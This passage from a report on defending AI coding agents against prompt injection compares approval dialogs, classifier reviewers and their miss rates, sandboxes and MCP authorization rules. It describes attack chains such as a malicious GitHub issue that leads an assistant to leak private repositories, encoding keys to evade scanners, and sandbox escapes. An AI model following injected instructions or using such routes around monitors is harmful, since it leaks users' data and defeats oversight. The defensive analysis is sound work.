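### What the approval dialog shows

The client may ask the developer to approve a call before it runs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that the developer has to judge both what the call would do and whether it fits the task. The developer can judge only what the approval dialog displays. Huang and colleagues tested seven clients in November 2025 and also compared their protections.

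| Client | Shows arguments | Warns of risks | How it detects injection | Checks descriptions | Keeps a log | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Fully | Yes | Looks for known signs of an attack | Partly | Yes | No |
| Claude Desktop | Partly | Yes | Relies on the model's training | No | Partly | Not known |
| Gemini CLI | Partly | Partly | Inconsistent checks | Partly | Not known | Possibly |
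| Claude Code | Partly | Partly | Does not | No | Not known | Possibly |
| Continue | Partly | Partly | Does not | No | Partly | No |
| Langflow | Poorly | Partly | Does not | No | No | No |
| Cursor | Poorly | No | Does not | No | No | Possibly |

"Poorly" means the dialog hid or cut off arguments or required a lot of scrolling, and "Fully" means it showed all of them clearly. Huang and colleagues based the sandbox column on documentation rather than tests.

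The column on detecting injection is unreliable. Claude Desktop got credit for its model's refusals, but Continue did not, although it ran the same model and also refused to read the secret files. Cline's warning about "an important security concern" is in the first person and reads like an ordinary reply from the model, so some of Cline's credit may belong to the model too. The "Fully" rating for Cline's dialog is also generous, because users had to scroll sideways to read long values.

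Still, most of the clients in the table prompted developers to approve calls they could not fully see. Hidden arguments are a design fault that vendors can fix. Guaranteeing that the dialog is accurate is harder because, as Rashidi demonstrated, the text shown for approval can differ from what the model receives.

### Approval fatigue

Developers who use Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so developers could approve this many even if they read every prompt. But they reject 39 percent of the work plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse when they are paying attention.

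Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission prompt. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

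People may be more careful on their own machines, where they have something to lose. But the commands in this study were openly dangerous, whereas a poisoned tool would supply a plausible excuse for its command. Anthropic published the study to support switching its users away from manual approval, so it had an interest in the result. The decline over a session does match older evidence, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker could benefit from this. The assistant queues many file edits, the poisoned tool adds one command, and the developer clicks "Approve All".

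Many developers turn off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed every command and another 43 percent allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

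### Current defaults

Two of the three best-known assistants now have a model review most risky calls before the developer sees them.

| Assistant | Default | What runs without review | Who reviews other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto-review, the recommended default since 29 May 2026 | Calls on the developer's allowlist, and shell commands that can run in the sandbox | A classifier, then the developer if the agent wants to go ahead despite a block |
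| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions | Common read-only commands, and anything the developer has approved in advance | The developer |
| Claude Code | Auto mode, since 14 August 2026 on Pro, Max and Team plans | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, and calls covered by narrow rules | A classifier, then the developer after repeated blocks |

According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company withdrew its "Ask Every Time" option for new users in May 2026, though they can still get the same behavior with an empty allowlist. Auto-review also covers MCP calls. On another page, Cursor still says that each MCP call needs individual approval, and describes the run modes as "best-effort guardrails". Cursor made the change because of fatigue; Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

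Copilot leaves approval to the developer by default, but VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists several ways around this. One checkbox approves every tool on an MCP server. Sessions that work in a separate copy of the project always run without asking. Companies can also set a different default. As its one protection aimed at text from strangers, VS Code can ask the developer to review a tool's result before the model reads it. This could have exposed the malicious support ticket in the Supabase attack, but only to a developer who read the tickets closely.

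In April 2026, OpenAI added a similar option to Codex, in which a second agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

### A model in place of the developer

Claude Code's classifier receives only the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that an attacker's text cannot reach the classifier through them, and removes the assistant's explanations so that a deceived assistant's justifications cannot influence the classifier. If text on a web page leads the assistant to post a password file to an outside address, the classifier receives that tool call along with a user request that never mentioned posting the file.

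The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. When it flags a call, the classifier examines the call again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of the assistant overstepping | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
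| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous calls through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Asking an assistant to "clean up" a pull request, for instance, does not authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

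The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. It stopped 800 that a person had approved and let through only 6 that a person had refused. That is a clear improvement for most developers, but Anthropic accepts that someone who carefully checks every action may give up some safety by relying on the classifier instead.

This classifier blocks the call, whereas the safety check that Claude Code dismissed in the two-channel attack only advised the model. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because the developer can review them later through version control. That is reasonable for source code, but a change to some settings files can start a program before the developer reviews it, so a client needs separate protection for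 those files.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using tools connected over MCP. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review.

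A reviewing model can check only the call it is given, so it would have missed the extra recipient that postmark-mcp added, just as a developer would have.

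## Limiting what a deceived assistant can reach and do

Scanners, approval prompts and reviewing models each miss some attacks. Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 18 published defences and found that most stopped fewer than half of attacks when a sophisticated attacker adapted to them. A security team can instead assume that an attacker has fooled the model and limit what the model's tool calls can reach.

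The malicious GitHub issue is a useful test of such limits because every part of the system works as designed. A stranger posts an issue in a public repository that gets the assistant to read the owner's private repositories and publish what it finds in a public pull request. A defence can stop the attack when the assistant reads the issue, reads the private repositories, or publishes what it found.

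| Defence | Step it breaks | Useful work it also blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Show the assistant only issues by trusted authors | Reading the issue | Handling bug reports from the public |
| Give the GitHub server a token for one repository | Reading the private repositories | Any task that spans repositories |
| Allow one repository per session | Reading the private repositories | Tasks that need two repositories at once |
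| Fix the plan before the model reads the issue | Reading the private repositories | Tasks in which the issue determines the next step |
| Give the server read-only access | Publishing | Opening pull requests and posting comments |
| Track where data came from and who may read it | Publishing | Some legitimate publishing, until the developer approves it |
| Scan outgoing calls for keys | None, unless the stolen text contains a key | Posting a harmless key on purpose, until the developer overrides the block |
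| Limit the network to listed sites, including GitHub | None | Reading documentation on unlisted sites |
| Run shell commands in a sandbox | None | Commands that need files or sites outside it |
| Allow only servers the company has approved | None | Trying a new server |
| Follow MCP's July 2026 authorization rules | None | Very little |

Five of these defences stop other attacks but do not block any step of this one, because the assistant contacts a permitted site through an approved server with a valid token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there.

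### Narrow credentials

GitHub's MCP server uses a token that the owner supplies. If the token covers only the public Pacman repository, GitHub refuses every request for a private one. The check happens on GitHub's computers and does not involve the model, so no wording in the issue can change the outcome.

The same refusal also interferes with ordinary work. A developer who fixes a shared library often has to update the programs that use it, which may be in other repositories. Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for this reason, though it sells an alternative. A developer who has to create a new token for every task will be tempted to create one that covers everything.

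With a read-only credential, the assistant can still read the private repositories but cannot open the pull request. The restriction also blocks much of the work developers connect GitHub for. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, about 17 percent of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's server.

A token limits only the server that holds it. The developer's machine usually has other credentials, such as those Git uses to fetch and upload code, and an assistant with a shell may be able to use them. The repository the token covers also remains exposed. In the Pacman example, if the token lets the assistant write to the game's repository, a malicious issue could steer the assistant into adding bad code there.

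### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposes to leave the token broad and restrict the order of calls. Its policy software checks each tool call against the earlier ones in the session. Let *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, … be the calls in order, and let *R* be the set of calls that act on a repository. The session is allowed only if, for every *i* < *j*,

(*c<sub>i</sub>* ∈ *R* and *c<sub>j</sub>* ∈ *R*) ⇒ (owner(*c<sub>i</sub>*) = owner(*c<sub>j</sub>*) and repo(*c<sub>i</sub>*) = repo(*c<sub>j</sub>*))

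In the attack, the first call lists the issues in the Pacman repository. The next call names a different, private repository, so the software blocks it. The developer can still work on the private repository in a new session with the same token, which makes this rule more convenient than a separate token for each repository.

The rule works only if the set *R* is complete, and some calls do not name a repository. When GitHub updated its server in August 2025, it added tools for gists, shareable snippets that a user can publish "without touching a repository". If the assistant is working in a private repository that contains a stranger's text, perhaps in a copied library, that text could get it to publish the surrounding code as a gist, and the session would still have used only one repository. Whoever writes the policy has to find such tools and add them. The policy also covers only the calls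 that pass through its software, so it would miss a shell command that uploads code with Git.

The rule is stricter than it needs to be in other cases. It blocks a session that reads two public repositories, even though reading them leaks nothing, because the rule compares repository names and has no information about who can read each repository.

### Scanning outgoing calls for keys

The August 2025 update also made GitHub's remote server scan the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories. If the scanner finds a key or password, the server blocks the call and gives the user a link to override the block. GitHub turned this on for all plans at no charge.

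Scanners can find keys because many services issue them in a fixed format, with a recognizable prefix and length. A string in that format is almost never ordinary text, so the scanner can block it without analyzing the rest of the message. An attacker may evade the scanner by having the model encode the key or split it into pieces.

Private source code has no such format. A function in a secret product can look just like one in a public library, and its text doesn't show whether the company has published it. A scanner would need a copy of all the company's private code for comparison, and could still miss a paraphrase or a summary of the design. GitHub says its scanner won't stop leaks of data other than secrets, or leaks through channels it doesn't scan. A key scanner would have found nothing to block in the Pacman pull request.

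### Network limits and sandboxes

A network allow-list lets the assistant's commands contact only certain sites. It works against an attacker who needs the assistant to download a script from an unknown address or send a file there. But a coding assistant's list will usually include GitHub, which hosts both private and public repositories. A filter that checks only the site's name cannot tell whether an upload is going to a private repository or a public one.

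Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, explain why no fixed list can solve this. Fetching a public web page is usually harmless, but the same request leaks data if the address contains something confidential. A fixed list must therefore either allow the site and risk leaks, or block it and stop harmless requests too. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox that permits e-mail lets an injected instruction send private data out in a plausible-looking message.

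Sandboxes in current coding assistants mainly restrict shell commands, limiting which files a command can read or change and which sites it can contact. In the GitHub attack, the assistant calls a remote MCP server instead of running a shell command. The server reads and writes the repositories on GitHub's side, so the sandbox has no effect on any step.

A local MCP server is not automatically inside the sandbox either, because the client starts it separately from the shell tool. The client or the developer has to sandbox the server too, which MCP's maintainers recommend but do not require. If a server outside the sandbox offers a tool for reading files, the model can use that tool to read files that its shell commands cannot.

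A sandbox can fail to protect the machine even when it isn't broken. In July 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported escapes and similar flaws in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, another Google coding tool. The researchers, from Pillar Security, rarely had to break the sandbox itself. Instead, the agent wrote something somewhere it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it or treated it as safe. CurXecute had worked similarly, through Cursor's MCP settings file.

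According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws that Pillar reported. Google accepted Pillar's two Antigravity findings as valid but did not patch them, judging them hard to exploit. Pillar objects that the attack only requires a developer to trust a poisoned repository, an everyday risk with these tools.

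Keeping the agent's files away from other programs would close this gap, but developers want to open, build and run the code it writes. A vendor therefore has to either identify and protect the files that can cause a program to run, or hold back all changes until they have been checked.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the conditions for a leak into a design rule. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

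- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the company needs some other reliable check. Meta's list is close to Willison's, but C includes changing things as well as sending data out, so the rule also applies to attacks meant to damage code or run a command.

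The assistant in the GitHub attack has all three properties, and its owner can remove any one of them. Without A, it reads only issues written by people the owner trusts. Without B, it can access the public repository but not the private ones. Without C, it drafts the pull request and the owner decides whether to publish it. In Meta's own example, a coding agent lacks A. The agent can use and change some of a company's live systems, so the company filters everything the agent reads by author, and people review items the filter has wrongly excluded.

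That arrangement suits a company whose agents work mainly on internal code, but not the maintainer of a popular open-source project, who needs help with reports from strangers. The maintainer could give up B by using a separate account with no private repositories, which is a small loss if all the work is public. A company with a private product and a public bug tracker has a harder choice and will often depend on a person's approval.

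Anthropic found that developers using Claude Code approve nearly all the permission prompts they get. Under the Rule of Two, the agent could work freely until it is about to publish or change something, and then ask once. A developer is more likely to read one request to publish private text than the fiftieth request to run a command. Meta notes that the rule can still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning.

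Meta also allows an agent to switch properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. The order matters because an instruction picked up on the web is still in the context when the agent reads the private data, and only the lack of external communication prevents a leak.

To apply the rule automatically, a client must know each tool's properties. MCP lets a server attach hints to its tools, for example that a tool only reads data or that it contacts outside parties. A tool with no hints counts as potentially destructive and able to contact outside parties. No current hint marks a tool as reading private data. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, five proposals for further hints or related features were open in March 2026, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and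 sensitivity. A malicious server can supply false hints, so the specification requires clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers advise using network controls or a sandbox where a guarantee is necessary.

### Planning before reading

The model in the GitHub attack opens the private repositories because it has read the issue. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, prevents this by using separate models to plan and to read untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's parts. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but cannot call tools. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

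Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the open issues and wants it sent to a colleague, Ana. The work proceeds like this:

1. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the issues, summarize them and send the summary to Ana.
2. The interpreter fetches the issues and marks their text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which also counts as untrusted.
4. The interpreter checks that the policy allows this summary to go to Ana, then sends it.

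The attacker's text can make the summary wrong or misleading, but it cannot add a step that opens a private repository, because the plan was complete before any model read the issue. It also cannot replace Ana's address, because the owner supplied it.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while keeping comparable task performance. But *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) points out that its tests used web and email agents and did not include coding work. A request to send a summary contains nearly everything the plan needs, but a request to fix the bug in issue 214 leaves the issue and the code to determine which files to open, what to change and which tests to run. Waiting for that information before planning lets untrusted text influence the plan again, while planning without it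 limits the assistant to work the developer could have specified in advance.

### Versions for coding agents

Two designs from 2026 try to keep the guarantee while letting the agent decide its next step as it goes.

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope on Pi, an open-source coding agent. Before the agent opens any file, a model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed set of permissions. Each permission is a pair

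Cap[*e*, *φ*]

where *e* is a type of action (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a test that the call's arguments must pass, such as being a path inside the source folder. The software stores the permissions outside the model's context, so later text cannot add to them.

CapScope then divides the work among several agents, each with only part of the permissions. One runs the tests but cannot edit source code, and another edits the code. If the test output contains a fake notice to replace a signing key, the agent that reads it cannot make the change.

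The researchers compared CapScope with three alternatives on five small Python repairs. They hid an instruction in one of five places, such as the README or the test output, and ran each combination three times.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
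| One set for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, a separate set for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list forbade familiar dangers, such as reading SSH keys, but it made almost no difference because the injected actions looked like normal project work. Agents under CapScope still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, so most of the protection came from the permission check.

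All three attacks that got past CapScope used the AGENTS.md file. A permission can be wider than the agent's part of the task requires. Injected text can also influence how the coordinating agent divides the work, so that a helper receives the permission the attacker needs.

The repairs took more than twice as long on average, partly because agents kept retrying actions CapScope had refused. A developer who was present could stop some of those retries. The test also used one inexpensive model and bugs that needed little exploration. In a large redesign, the files needed would be harder to predict, so CapScope would refuse more legitimate steps or start with broader permissions.

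CapScope alone would not stop the GitHub leak. It controls files and commands, and Bouras and colleagues say it is not a confidentiality mechanism, because a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data. An MCP client could apply the same idea to server calls by giving the agent that reads issues no access to private repositories.

#### Following the data

FLOWSH, the system by Kim and colleagues at Microsoft and other institutions, follows the data itself. It uses information-flow control, which attaches two labels to everything the agent reads. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are the people on both lists:

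readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Applied to the GitHub attack, the labels are:

| Data | Trusted source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's issue | No | Everyone |
| The private repositories | Yes | The owner |
| Anything the model writes after reading both | No | The owner |

One policy Kim and colleagues describe lets data out if its source is trusted or if every recipient is allowed to read it. The pull request fails both tests, because it depends on a stranger's text and everyone can read it, so the system stops it and asks the owner. If the assistant had read only the issue, it could have opened a pull request without asking, because everyone is allowed to read the issue. Invariant Labs' rule would have stopped the assistant earlier, but it would also have blocked many harmless sessions.

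Earlier systems of this kind handled tools with predictable effects, such as sending an e-mail. Shell commands are harder to handle because even a short one can start a program that reads many files and contacts several sites. FLOWSH runs the command in a sandbox, records which files it opens, and inspects its network traffic through a proxy. It checks each request before sending it because the data cannot be taken back afterwards. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows it or the developer approves. Programs outside the sandbox cannot act on the changes before that check, which addresses part of the problem Pillar found.

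FLOWSH also stores the labels with the files, so they persist between sessions. If a system's rules reset with each session, an attacker can get the assistant to save private data or a malicious instruction in a file and use it in a later session, when the system no longer has a record of its source.

Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, FLOWSH needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. On 17 office-type tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 7.9 points lower.

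None of 19 prompt injection attacks succeeded against FLOWSH with approvals turned off, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. Because FLOWSH applies fixed rules instead of relying on a model's judgement, the small sample matters less than whether the labels are right and the monitoring catches every route. The guarantee would mean little unless a company labelled its files correctly.

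Kim and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and the CapScope tests placed injections in project files and test output, so neither evaluation covers tool poisoning by a malicious MCP server. A client could label a stranger's tool descriptions as untrusted, but they enter the context at the start of a session, so nearly everything the assistant did afterwards would count as untrusted too. The client would then have to ask the user about many more actions or hide those descriptions from most sessions.

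### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changed

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 made it harder to steal or misuse the tokens that clients use with remote servers. MCP had no authorization rules when it launched in 2024. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the changes since then. The March 2025 version adopted OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. The June 2025 version tied each token to one server, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for other services.

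The new revision addresses clients that confuse one login service with another. A client may use several login services, and an attacker who runs one can try to trick the client into handing over a login code issued by an honest one. The client must now record which service it expects and compare that with the name in the reply before using the code. The revision only encourages login services to include their name, and a client may accept a reply without a name if the service does not advertise that it includes one. Clients must also keep the credentials they receive from each login service separate.

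The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement describes a move from letting clients register themselves with each login service to having each client identify itself with a web address where its details are published. Requests to remote servers must also state the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a company's gateway can allow or block a tool without reading the rest of the message.

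These rules leave a great deal to the people who build clients and servers:

| Matter | Strength in the specification |
|---|---|
| Using authorization at all | Optional |
| Rejecting tokens issued for another server | Required of servers |
| Passing the client's token on to another service | Forbidden to servers |
| Requesting only the permissions a task needs | Recommended to clients |
| Issuing tokens that soon expire | Recommended to login services |
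| Showing the user a call's inputs before sending it | Recommended to clients |

Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client's access can become much broader over a long session. If a server doesn't indicate which permissions a request needs, the client asks for all those on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only the basic ones. When a later call needs more, *Authorization* advises the client to request the new permissions together with the old ones.

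These rules don't apply to local servers. Under the specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings and files on the developer's machine. An assistant can often read such files, and the attack in the first tool poisoning demonstration stole credentials from one such file.

For remote servers, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains that a stolen token lets an attacker make requests that look legitimate. Binding tokens to one server and letting them expire limits the damage. In the GitHub attack, however, nobody steals a token. The owner's client sends the requests to the right server, so they would pass every check in the revision.

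MCP no longer has protocol-level sessions, so servers that need to remember something between calls, such as an open browser window, now give the model a short identifier called a handle. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that an attacker who reads or plants a handle through prompt injection has a valid credential. But for servers that check who is calling, the specification describes a handle as "a name, not a capability" and advises the server to verify the caller's rights on every call. Kale's warning still applies to servers that skip this check, and to servers without authorization, where anyone with the handle can use it.

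Kale is also right that more of the work now falls to clients and company gateways. For example, Invariant Labs' rule compares calls within a session, but the protocol no longer identifies sessions. The client can still apply the rule because it has the whole conversation. A gateway would need the client to supply its own session identifier. It would also need the repository's name, which a server can have copied into a header by marking that parameter.

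### Company lists of approved servers

A post published by the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports MCP, says that developers at many companies had connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before anyone responsible for the company's systems could ask about them. A list of approved servers gives the company a chance to ask before developers connect them.

GitHub Copilot's plugin-only setting limits which servers developers can use. But Cursor's run-mode allowlist only determines which calls skip review, so leaving a server off the list does not by itself prevent a developer from installing it. Anthropic says administrators can set up MCP connections in Claude through the system that manages employees' logins.

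A list of approved servers must identify each one by more than its name. A company that approved Postmark's server by name alone could have let in the malicious copy. For a local server, the entry should specify the publisher and an exact version. For a remote server, it can specify the address, but the operator could still change the tools after approval (a rug pull). Dhamsania recommends a gateway in front of all the servers. The gateway can store approved tool definitions and report any change. It also lets the company set one policy for what to check and record, instead of leaving that to each server's developer.

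Neither the list nor the gateway would stop the GitHub attack if servers were checked separately, because almost any company would approve GitHub's official server. As the Model Context Protocol blog points out, the risk depends on the whole session, so a company could also set rules for what a session may combine. For example, it might allow the GitHub server with a token for public repositories in sessions that read outside bug reports, and allow a token for private code only in sessions where the assistant can neither read strangers' text nor publish anything.
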